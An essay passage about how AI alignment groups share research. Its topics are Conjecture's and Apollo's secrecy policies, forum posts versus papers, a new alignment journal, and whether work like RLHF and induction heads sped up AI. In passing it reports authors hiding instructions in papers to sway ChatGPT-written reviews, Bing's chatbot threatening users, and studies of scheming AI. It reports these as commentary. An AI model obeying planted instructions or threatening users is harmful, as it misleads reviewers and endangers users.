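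Beren wanted people to call an idea infohazardous only with strong evidence that it was a substantial advance, worked on real systems at scale, was not already well known and had no safety implications. This standard would have stopped people from classing the reinvented ideas as infohazards, but it is too strict as a general rule because it would allow the release of an early theoretical insight that doesn't work yet but becomes dangerous once others build on it, which is what MIRI feared most. Doing a literature search and a small private test before keeping a project secret for long would catch most false alarms with much less risk.

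### Who adopted similar rules

In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture said the policy was binding on all its employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

Apollo Research (2023), which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, published a policy with the same three labels as Conjecture's. It said it had drawn on an earlier scheme of privacy levels and on its own experience with infohazard policies. Apollo starts out stricter than Conjecture, because every new project begins as secret, whether or not it looks dangerous. But release is simpler, because the director normally sets the label after consulting whoever proposed the project, and no group has to agree unanimously. Private projects are shared with all of Apollo's employees and any outsiders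 it selects, which is a much clearer group than Conjecture's. Apollo also promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) still takes this approach. New projects start at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to make the case. Apollo is also cautious because AI companies give it access to valuable models and would stop if it leaked their secrets.

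Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, is a weaker example because it stated its intentions rather than a set of rules. When announcing the group in April 2023, its founder, Tamsin Leake, called Conjecture's document "a sensible precedent for handling matters of internal sharing". For outside readers, Leake planned to use unlisted posts by default, which open only with the link. Apollo is therefore the clearest case of another organization publicly adopting a system like Conjecture's, and it left out the parts that readers had criticized most.

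Conjecture itself made few changes to the rules. A later version, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), was on its website in December 2024. It identifies Leahy's successors as coordinator by job title and no longer suggests any outside reviewers by name, but it still requires outside approval before release. It also drops the promise to write better guidelines for choosing a label, without adding new ones.

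### Conjecture after 2022

Conjecture kept publishing under the policy. Its website lists 23 articles from the seven months after the company announced the rules, many of them on the inner workings of language models. The last, from February 2023, introduced cognitive emulation, the company's new main direction.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* aims for AI that is good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Developers usually give AI new abilities by training a larger network whose workings nobody understands. Conjecture wanted to build systems from simpler parts, keep track of every part it couldn't explain, and limit the whole system to roughly human abilities. The systems would copy the logic of human thinking, not the physical brain. Conjecture accepted that this was a slower route to AGI but considered it much safer.

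Outside reviewers had read the post under the infohazard policy, so Conjecture was following at least that part of the procedure. But the company said it would share few technical details for now, because most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. As Conjecture moved all its effort to cognitive emulation, it came to withhold its most important research. Sorting research by project then made little difference to outsiders, because Conjecture had only one main project and kept most of it secret.

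One commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* now expected much less from the company. The commenter argued that a small organization contributes most through work that others can combine with their own, such as Conjecture's interpretability research, and that cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another commenter liked the proposal because it was so different from other approaches. Because Conjecture withheld the details, other groups couldn't use even the parts that worked, which strengthened the first commenter's objection.

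The website lists only eight articles for the following twelve months, two of them on technical work with neural networks. The others include policy proposals, a staff survey and the transcript of a discussion from 2022. Secrecy may explain some of the drop, but Conjecture was also putting more effort into products and public policy. It had decided that it should have pursued products and venture capital sooner, and started a product arm, Lemma Labs, in late 2022.

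Cognitive emulation gradually became a product as well. On a web page still online in August 2026, Conjecture described building AI from components, training language models for narrow and predictable tasks, and using the results to automate people's workflows.

By then Conjecture was winding down, and Leahy had become US director of ControlAI. Conjecture's rules set no expiry date for secrets and no procedure for releasing them if the company closed.

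## The case for quick forum posts instead of papers

Researchers who prefer forum posts to papers mostly want to save time and get criticism sooner. They also want to share kinds of work that academic venues tend to reject.

### The time a paper takes

In a November 2022 comment on Conjecture's retrospective, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda guessed that in one full day he could find something "mildly cool" and worth a rough blog post. Turning the same finding into a paper could easily take several more weeks. Conference review then takes four months, and rejection is common, with NeurIPS accepting only about a quarter of submissions in 2025. The largest machine-learning conferences have deadlines roughly four months apart, so a paper rejected once usually waits at least eight months for acceptance.

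Journals can take much longer. Ben Levinstein and Soares put a draft of their decision theory paper online in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020.

Other researchers could read a draft while it is under review. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* argued that computer scientists already work quickly by posting preprints and presenting at conferences. Review mainly burdens the authors, who have to answer reviewers and revise when they could be doing new research.

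Soares expected each of MIRI's results to depend on the one before, and in that kind of research, delays in writing add up. If five results form a chain and researchers spend three months writing up each one before anyone else sees it, writing adds 15 months. If each result takes two weeks to write up as a post, writing adds ten weeks. The real difference is probably smaller because colleagues talk before they publish, but even half of it would matter to people who expect AGI within a few years. Conjecture thought that solving alignment in so short a time would require progress "significantly faster than traditional science."

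Quick posting can also bring corrections that a reviewer might not be able to supply. In November 2022 a Conjecture researcher described an OpenAI language model that gave nearly the same answer to an open-ended question every time. The researcher blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People who knew more about the model then told the researcher that OpenAI had not trained it that way, and the researcher added a correction. Conjecture pointed readers to the correction in its retrospective later that month. An anonymous conference reviewer would probably not have known how OpenAI trained the model.

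### Work that academic venues turn away

In a footnote to his 2018 strategy post, Soares wrote that perhaps his main discomfort with academic publishing was that he knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they used to be confused about something and were now a little less confused. He thought this was partly because a new insight of this kind usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an impressive practical result.

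Soares was excited about logical induction because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now they could. No particular algorithm or theorem in the paper excited him, but an academic paper has to be about the algorithm and the theorems. He apologized that every paper he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him beforehand.

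His apology suggests that readers misunderstood MIRI's motives partly because the papers left out the explanation those readers needed. That is at least as good a reason to share the same ideas in plainer form as to stop sharing them.

Soares's complaint is weaker outside AI conferences. Philosophers regularly publish papers that mainly clear up a confusion, and a leading philosophy journal accepted one of his own. He could also have put a frank account of his confusion on arXiv without persuading any reviewer. That has since become harder for some conceptual work, because in October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science position papers and review articles that had not already passed peer review.

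Exploratory work is another poor fit for papers. When a group announced plans for a peer-reviewed alignment journal in March 2026, a commenter on *An Alignment Journal* mentioned some investigations that probably couldn't be published in a journal. The commenter thought they might be condensed into a good paper about a fifth as long, but hoped the journal would include that kind of work anyway. Much of what an author would cut is likely to be false starts and side questions, which most readers won't miss but someone planning a similar project might.

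Failed experiments are even harder to publish in academic venues, though they can be very useful. Conferences rarely accept a paper whose only finding is that something didn't work, so researchers have little reason to write one. But if ten researchers would each spend two weeks on the same bad idea, the first to try it can save the others a total of up to 18 weeks by writing a short post.

As Nanda understood it, academics avoid discussing partial results, especially in public, because if someone else publishes the same result first, their own work becomes harder to publish and less impressive to others. He called this "pretty crippling" to healthy collaboration, though he didn't blame people for following their incentives. He thought organizations like Conjecture had an advantage because most of their staff were not aiming for academic careers.

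A dated post shows who had an idea first, which gives some protection against scooping, though a hiring committee may not give much credit for it. The fear of being scooped makes less sense for a researcher whose main goal is to get alignment solved. If another group finishes her half-built idea in a month, she loses some credit but still gets the result she wanted.

### Why Conjecture polished its work anyway

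Conjecture didn't need to please academic reviewers, but it still spent too long on polish. In the retrospective, it said this was because it had wanted to look good to funders and avoid embarrassment.

Conjecture spent "a few months" of its first eight months making its research easier for funders to understand, and later decided that it had overestimated how much this would help it raise money. It called the fear of embarrassment "a bad policy" and promised to publish faster, including work that was imperfect and "sometimes even stupid." Conversations with many interpretability researchers had also convinced it that short experiments and unpublished work contained a lot of knowledge worth sharing. Infohazards stayed under its secrecy rules.

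Conjecture had gained little from the extra polish. Its most carefully finished interpretability paper proposed studying a network through polytopes instead of single neurons. Polytopes are regions of the network's internal activity in which it behaves like a linear function. By November, Conjecture thought the idea had negligible practical use for the time being. A rougher version would probably have led it to the same conclusion sooner.

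Conjecture was also replacing long research projects with much shorter cycles. It said its interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six, which would mean learning more than three times as fast. That comparison overstates the benefit of shorter cycles, because Conjecture was also hiring and building its computing infrastructure during the first six months, and the team may have needed the early work to make sense of the later results.

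Alex Flint, another commenter, was doubtful about two-week research sprints. He thought alignment research had historically been "a long slow slog" and that people who made real progress had usually thought about the problem for a long time. This is a good objection to short research cycles but not to quick publication, since a researcher can work on one problem for years and still post notes every month.

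Funders and peers had much the same effect on Conjecture that reviewers have on academics, which weakens the idea that leaving academia frees researchers from other people's expectations. A lower standard is also not always enough to get people writing. Nanda set himself a much lower bar for posts and admitted that he had still mostly procrastinated.

### Two examples from 2026

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, has written about AGI safety online since 2019, at first as a hobby. He studies how to align a future AI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does. He posted his latest yearly review, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on December 4.

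In his 2025 review, Byrnes explains how a blog post might one day affect a real system. He imagines developers who have a slot in their code labeled "reward function" and don't know what to put there. If they notice the danger in time, they may search the literature, and he wants them to find clear explanations and workable ideas. His writing has to be public and easy to follow for this, but it doesn't need a journal's approval.

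Readers also improve his work. In 2025 a coworker, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in a draft of two posts, and Byrnes completely rethought and rewrote them. A commenter's patient skepticism led directly to two more posts. Byrnes also posted a question about something that confused him and got several helpful answers, of which he singled out Connor Leahy's. In his review, he said where he had given up on a topic and admitted that he might no longer stand by everything in one of that year's posts.

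Some readers told Byrnes that they wanted to cite his 15-post introduction to the subject, but couldn't or wouldn't cite Alignment Forum posts. A volunteer turned the series into a 200-page PDF, and Byrnes put it on a preprint server. He had written the posts in 2022, so readers could use the ideas for about three years before the citable version existed, and by then he knew people wanted one. Byrnes can post first and make a citable version later partly because the Astera Institute has funded him since August 2022, so he doesn't need papers to keep an academic job.

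The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, publishes papers but also uses its blog to explain where its research is going. In June 2026, Winer (2026) wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* to replace two outdated public accounts. ARC's plans had developed a lot in about 15 months, and much of what it now considered central was in neither account. Winer said he was giving his own view, not speaking for ARC.

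ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it about 99.9 percent of the time. ARC therefore tries to calculate the rate from the model's internal workings, using methods it calls "mechanistic." Winer admitted that ARC has no clear definition of this word. He offered the rule of thumb that you should never assume behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have, but warned that readers would still not fully understand the concept.

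A conference reviewer could reasonably reject a paper that didn't define its central term, but someone thinking of joining the work would find it useful to know that the definition is missing. ARC has reason to want such readers, because Winer thinks the research would be easy to divide among academics in different fields. He linked to separate posts for the technical results, including a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than by running it on random inputs.

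### Who checks a forum post

The main objection to posts is that nobody has to check them. The developers of the Alignment Forum hoped that an online forum would provide faster and more thorough peer review than a journal or conference. But according to *An Alignment Journal*, written in April 2026 by the organizers of the planned journal, posts and preprints come out extremely quickly and a few get deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular often lack expert review. Academic institutions regard reviews of posts and preprints as informal, so experts get little reward for the time they spend on them. The organizers plan to pay and credit reviewers.

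Readers comment on what interests them, which may not be what most needs checking. In July and August 2026, Byrnes published a post about rebellions against meritocracies that drew 48 comments and a longer one on the dangers of building AGI with reinforcement learning and search that drew 16. Byrnes is well known on the site, but a newcomer with a difficult proof might get no comments.

Forum authors don't have to answer the comments they get. MIRI left the best objections to its 2018 policy unanswered in the thread, and Conjecture did the same with its infohazard policy. Researchers who ignored conference reviewers this way would risk rejection.

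Critics also worry that forum readers share the author's assumptions, which is only partly true. Byrnes wrote that practically everyone working on AGI safety thinks many of the others have projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. But most agree that AGI is possible and could be catastrophic, so they are unlikely to challenge a post on those points. When Byrnes wanted to argue with skeptics about the economic effects of superintelligence, he went to Twitter, and he doesn't think he changed their minds. The forum also favors a certain style of research, as a commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* noted, so people who read only the forum miss relevant work from university groups.

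Academic reviewers share assumptions too, and many know little about alignment. For a topic like agent foundations, most of the people able to find a subtle mistake may already read the forum, but no editor asks them to look for one.

Careful checking matters more when other people will build on a result. An author deciding whether to spend another month on an early idea can learn enough from a few good comments. But if each of five results in a chain has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all five are right only about 59 percent of the time. If careful checking raises each chance to 98 percent, the figure is about 90 percent. Researchers can get much of that benefit without writing a paper every time, by posting early and then asking a particular expert to check any result that others have started to use.

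## The case for writing papers

David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks alignment researchers outside academia should write papers and send them to machine-learning conferences. In *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), he condenses several conversations with such researchers into one. They tell him that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. He asks about the people they don't know, who might have useful expertise and are taking safety more seriously as AI improves. They concede the point but say they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, then say nobody has the time or wants to. Krueger concludes that funders should make grants conditional on producing work that outsiders can read and judge.

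Machine-learning researchers find earlier work mostly through conference proceedings, scholarly search engines and the reference lists of other papers. Forum posts rarely appear there, so Krueger's strangers may not find them even though they are public. A paper also has a fixed version that others can cite, and each citation can lead more readers to it.

Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation, that researchers who don't publish have a "moat" around their work, because anyone who wants to join in has to talk to them and nobody more skilled can make the work obsolete. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post for free. One thought it far more likely that researchers exaggerate the effort papers take because academic writing is boring. Krueger replied that he was describing an effect of not publishing and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. His description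 fits secret research much better than forum posts, because no outsider could improve on MIRI's new program or show that it was failing while MIRI kept it internal.

### Writing for strangers

An author writing for readers in another department has to define the terms, list the assumptions and say what the evidence is, because those readers can't fill gaps in the argument that a close colleague would often fill without noticing. This had helped at MIRI, where Soares said that writing the logical induction paper left its authors less confused.

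MIRI's *2018 Update*, the post that announced nondisclosure, contains another argument for showing research to outsiders, though Soares didn't intend it as one. He wrote that respectable scientists "can smell nonsense" and can correctly tell when someone's concepts are still incoherent. If so, MIRI could have tested its half-formed concepts by showing them to such scientists. They would also have rejected some sound ideas just for being unfamiliar, but MIRI had few other tests.

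Soares counted Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the theory behind calculus, among his historical examples of deconfusion. Cauchy published much of it in an 1821 textbook for engineering students. He also stated a theorem that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite total at every point, the total is continuous too. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel, a Norwegian in his early twenties, published a counterexample, the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …, whose terms are all continuous but whose sum jumps at x = π. Mathematicians took about twenty more years to identify the condition Cauchy had missed.

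Abel could correct Cauchy because Cauchy had stated the claim exactly and published it. No referee was involved, so the example supports precise public writing more than it supports peer review.

Writing a paper can make alignment researchers' informal beliefs precise enough to dispute. Many of these researchers fear that an AI system which optimizes too hard for an imperfect version of human values will cause a catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a paper under review at the new Alignment Journal, formalizes this fear. It defines an agent's value function as catastrophic if pursuing it with unlimited optimizing power would push expected human value below a chosen threshold, and gives conditions under which developers would deploy such an agent even after an idealized form of alignment training. Skeptics who found the original fear vague can now identify which conditions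 they think are unrealistic.

### What a paper costs its authors

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, made the longest argument for papers in the comments on *Publish or perish*. He said researchers write too few papers because they ask whether a paper is worth their own time, when most of the benefit goes to other people. He also thought it was easy to believe you were making progress on work that reviewers would quickly demolish because it repeated something you hadn't read or because you hadn't thought it through.

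His main opponent was a blogger who had worked on alignment full-time for two years, mostly through neuroscience, without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. The blogger pointed out that academics already write too many papers to advance their careers, and argued that getting some projects' results into a machine-learning conference might halve the amount of real research, or do more harm if it changed which problems people chose. The blogger expected academics who care about AI risk to bring good ideas into academia anyway, and thought that blogging and talking to neuroscientists had reached far more of them than papers would have. Some authors had said that the blogger might be the first person to read their paper closely, apart from their collaborators and referees.

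Manheim replied that few people are so proactive, and that the blogger had a PhD. Younger researchers without one need some record that strangers will take seriously. This seems right, so the same advice shouldn't go to everyone. An established writer with a following loses little by skipping papers, while a newcomer may lose the chance of an academic job or an outside collaborator.

Turning existing work into a paper takes time, but often less than a whole new project. Issa Rice wrote a post on why people work on agent foundations in probably under 20 hours, not counting earlier reading and thinking, and then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper for arXiv. Manheim, the coauthor, guessed he had added 20 to 60 more. He thought the extra text, figures and citations had improved it, but the scholarly style and the struggle with margins had not. Manheim advises people to start with arXiv,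 which brings much of the benefit without the work of going through review. They can also submit the paper to a journal for feedback and decide later whether to finish the process.

Reviewers' comments may be the least valuable part of peer review. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* who had published a few physics papers recalled one useful remark from a referee, which pointed out a typo in an equation. Another researcher, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, argued in a comment on *Publish or perish* that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from the analysis. Manheim seems to gain more from anticipating review than from the comments, because "my thinking needs to be clearer for reviewed work."

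Outside reviewers are most useful for pointing out work that authors have missed. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability avoid mainstream venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. But writing papers isn't enough to prevent insularity, because disinterested people also have to read and criticize them. Transformer also quotes a team of researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language research of fifty years ago, a cautionary tale of confirmation bias. A small, overlapping group had written most of the scheming papers, and its members already believed that dangerous AI was near.

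### The 2023 critique of Conjecture

In June 2023 two anonymous critics, one of them a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience, wrote in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that most of Conjecture's public research was below the standard of the average machine-learning conference paper. They knew that some of its staff preferred to release small, regular updates, but thought that even several of these combined would at best pass for a workshop paper, which has to meet a much lower standard.

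The critics complained above all that readers couldn't tell what Conjecture was assuming, how sure it was, or why. They said the posts offered isolated observations that nobody then built on or properly tested in other settings. Their main example was *Simulators*. They found its framing helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought most researchers working on language model alignment already had similar ideas. Its bolder claims were new, such as the suggestion that a model playing a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent, but the critics found no rigorous argument or experimental evidence for them. They didn't object to starting with something like an op-ed, as long as the authors eventually tested the ideas.

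They also wrote that when Conjecture did provide evidence, it "appears to be cherry picked." This is a serious charge, and by their own standard they should have given an example so that readers could check it.

Conjecture's critics thought that its bar for posting was too low, and that this made good work harder to find and diluted standards in the field. In the summary of their critique, they wrote that the low bar "increases the signal to noise ratio," which is the opposite of what they meant. The error remained even though they had sent a draft to Conjecture and asked several experienced researchers for comments.

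Conjecture had criticized itself for spending too long on polish, while the critics found many of its posts hard to understand and evaluate. Both criticisms could be right, because months of work on the prose won't help readers tell which claims come from an experiment and which from a hunch.

Their remedies were mostly cheap:

- Colleagues should review each piece of work for rigor before Conjecture released it.
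- Authors should work through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, without following it rigidly. It asks about such things as assumptions, data, the number of training runs and the spread of the results.
- Each post should give the authors' confidence in a claim and say whether it rests on a conceptual argument, a theoretical result or an experiment.
- Conjecture should turn its best projects into conference-level papers and find experienced machine-learning researchers to advise or join it. It had not yet published anything peer-reviewed.

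Only the last of these requires a paper. Conjecture could have adopted the other three in a week while still posting on the Alignment Forum.

Conjecture called the document "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and refused to answer it line by line. It said that the critics had relied on outdated plans and private discussions, and it asked them to rewrite the post as a set of questions. The critics replied that more than 90 percent of the post came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture did agree that its research output "has been weak" and said it had already acknowledged this publicly. It didn't say whether it would adopt any of the remedies.

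Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave a better defense in the comments, though he had his own criticisms of Conjecture. He said most of the posts included a warning that their findings were preliminary, so it was unfair to hold them to a standard they weren't meant to meet. He thought publishing early made work easier to criticize and so improved it in the end. He also said Conjecture was trying many ideas in search of one big success, and that a group doing this will have little to show until it succeeds. If critics punish such groups for weak early results, he argued, researchers will choose safe, incremental projects and alignment will become "academia 2.0."

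Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how funders should choose between groups on this view. Anyone can claim to be pursuing a big success, so funders need some reason to expect one from this team in particular. The critics added that $10 million and about twenty staff was a lot to devote to speculation. They would have been more impressed by rigorous negative results that saved other people from dead ends.

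Hobbhahn answered that funders should look at how a group works as well as what it has produced. As evidence that the posts were useful, he said that several independent researchers he knew had changed direction because of Conjecture's short pieces on sparse coding and the structure of weight matrices, which about three people had produced in two weeks. The critics called this a positive update.

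Hobbhahn was right about sparse coding. The method uses a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed signals inside a language model, and within about a year it was one of the most popular methods in interpretability. The critics had mentioned the post only in passing because they chose examples that Conjecture's leaders were excited about in the third quarter of 2022, before it appeared. But one promising short post doesn't justify publishing unclear ones. Other researchers still had to run careful experiments to learn how far to trust the method, and clear statements of what Conjecture had and hadn't tested would have helped them.

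### A journal for alignment research

In 2018 Soares complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report that they had become less confused. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* later agreed that work like logical induction was "very hard to publish" at the main conferences, but thought that belonging to a prestigious field made up for this. Others feared that a separate journal would isolate alignment further and do little for anyone's career.

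The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in September 2026 and has since opened submissions to everyone. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. They want theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong." They also ask for more negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain.

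Soares's complaint is therefore only partly true today. He could submit the logical induction paper, or an account of why an attempt to define "optimization" failed, but not a report that the word seemed slightly clearer to him in a way he couldn't explain. When a reader of *An Alignment Journal* asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organizers replied, "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning."

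Conjecture would have had more trouble. The editors expect to reject, without review, interpretability work that reports findings in a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They expect to do the same with essays that set out an agenda or position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. That would probably exclude much of what Conjecture published in 2022, so work of that kind would still have to be published on the forums.

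The Alignment Journal accepts preprints in any format, so authors don't have to fit a manuscript to a template. They normally have to post the paper on arXiv or a similar server first, but the editors make exceptions for types of paper that the server doesn't allow.

Reviewers get paid, and *An Alignment Journal* suggests one possible scale of $100 per review plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The organizers consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. In an earlier conference trial, they offered reviewers up to $500. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterward.

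Each accepted paper is published with a summary in which one or more of its reviewers describe its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and say who should read it. Authors can argue about the wording, but if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they must accept it or withdraw the paper. The summary answers part of the complaint that peer review wastes expert effort, because it shares the reviewers' judgment with readers, who at most journals learn only that a paper was accepted. It would also have told readers of Conjecture's posts how far to believe each claim, which the critics said the posts didn't make clear.

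It's too early to judge the Alignment Journal's results. It lists four papers under review, which together need nine reviewers and have three. The organizers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which would remove most of the delay that forum writers object to, but they admit the project could fail.

### More papers than reviewers can read

The journal is opening at a bad time for peer review. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had 22,977 submissions to review in full, according to an overview of reviewing tools by the Alignment Journal. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need almost 69,000 reviews. AI also makes papers easier to produce, and the organizers wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that low-quality AI-written submissions might become a bigger problem as the journal grows.

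Transformer describes overworked academics already handing their reviews to ChatGPT. Some authors responded by hiding instructions in their papers to get a favorable review from the chatbot, and ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had to forbid it. The Alignment Journal can pay human reviewers because it is small. Paying $3,000 a paper at AAAI's volume would cost almost $69 million.

AI can do some of the checking too. The Alignment Journal reports that AAAI-26 gave each of its fully reviewed submissions one clearly labeled AI review, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with an especially large gap for finding technical errors. The AI was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

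A forum author can run the same kind of check on a draft post, so catching technical mistakes is becoming a weaker reason to write a paper. Reaching academics and getting an expert's judgment of what matters are still good reasons, though that judgment is hard to get when a conference has to review more than 20,000 papers.

AI also weakens the main argument against papers, which is that they take weeks to write, because a model can now do much of the drafting, formatting and literature search. But researchers who leave the writing to a model may miss the benefit that Soares and his colleagues got from working out how to explain logical induction.

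## Can alignment research speed up dangerous AI?

Alignment research has probably sped up AI at least once. In the clearest case, safety researchers developed a training method that companies then used to turn language models into popular products. People who followed this closely still disagree about whether the method brought powerful AI closer by days or months.

Publishing alignment research can speed up dangerous AI in several ways. A new method may make existing models more useful, which attracts customers and investment. An insight into how networks work may lead someone to a better architecture or a cheaper way to train. A paper with no directly usable results may still persuade other researchers that a direction is worth pursuing. MIRI worried mostly about insights, while Conjecture's policy also covered methods and drawing attention to research directions.

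### From human feedback to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He saw it as a step toward harder techniques, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complicated for them to judge alone. The first agents learned simple behaviors in toy environments, and a language-model prototype in mid-2017 didn't look good enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano's group then refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and colleagues used it for InstructGPT,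 a model that follows instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He guessed that his part in RLHF and early language-model training had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

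Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. This sounded absurd to Christiano until Habryka explained that he put total investment at $200 to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He then estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

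Those estimates are for the whole product. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be four weeks or more. Christiano thought OpenAI could have done about as well by training the model to imitate good sample conversations. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, trained with and without RLHF, that showed real but modest differences. A commenter added that ChatGPT's convenient interface may have mattered more, because OpenAI already sold developers access to a model that followed instructions, and it had never taken off in the same way.

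Microsoft's Bing chatbot is evidence for Habryka's side. It became notorious in February 2023 for threatening its users, and it apparently had no RLHF, though bad training may explain the threats instead. A company needs a chatbot that rarely embarrasses it, and comparing chatbots on ordinary questions doesn't measure how often they do so well. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said of his own company's early work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." RLHF probably did a lot to make chatbots fit for release, though it may have done less to improve their abilities.

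Christiano's main defense is that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, answers in *What just happened?* (2026) that the "someone else" was usually another alignment researcher. He recounts that Irving moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic built a similar assistant and presented it as a way of tackling alignment directly. If each group goes ahead because the others will, they can all use the same excuse. This weakens Christiano's defense but doesn't defeat it, because ordinary engineers would have looked for ways to train chatbots on people's preferences once chatbots were obviously valuable. The alignment researchers probably brought RLHF forward by a year or two at most, and AI as a whole by much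 less.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would create an "overhang." People would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they noticed, which would cancel most of the delay. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other input would remain the bottleneck. The argument could be right about any one of these inputs, but not all at once. Ngo also thinks most of the harder techniques RLHF was meant to lead to were never developed, so there is less benefit to weigh against the harm.

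Withholding the RLHF papers might not have prevented much of this. OpenAI built ChatGPT from its own staff's research, and Irving could take what he knew to DeepMind without publishing anything. Researchers who fear this kind of harm should think more about where they work and what they work on than about whether to publish.

### Induction heads in new architectures

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms inside transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. When a word reappears in a text, an induction head finds what followed it earlier and predicts that the same thing will follow again. If a passage has mentioned Marie Curie, for example, the head predicts "Curie" after the next "Marie". The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

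Some alignment researchers later worried that this finding had helped people design more efficient networks, and the architecture papers confirm that it did. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size memory as it goes through the text, which needs much less computation for long texts. In 2022, however, such models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

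In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find the reason. They tested small models on two toy tasks and cited Anthropic's work as evidence that the tasks mattered. In the induction task, a model must recall which symbol came after a special marker. In the recall task, it sees several pairs of symbols, then gets the first half of one pair and must supply the second.

| Two-layer model | Induction task | Recall task |
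|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

*Accuracy of earlier state space models, H3 and attention*

From these failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models had trouble remembering what followed a particular event and comparing words at different points in a text. They designed H3 to do both. On ordinary web text, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, against 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 or more for the earlier state space models. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

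Other designers built on H3. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to work out which properties of attention to copy. Their network matched a transformer at 335 million parameters with 20 percent less computation. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao used intuition from induction heads and a copying task to develop their main innovation, which lets a state space model select what to retain based on its input. Their model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. *Zoology* (2023) named the practice of designing networks from interpretability findings "mechanistic design."

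Anthropic's finding helped these designers identify a weakness and test for it, but much of their design came from elsewhere. H3 borrows from linear attention, an older way to reduce the computation attention requires, and Mamba's speed depends on an algorithm designed for the memory of graphics chips. Researchers had also been building networks for associative recall since 1969, as *Zoology* points out, and had tested several types of network on it by 2017. Someone would probably have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper, though perhaps later.

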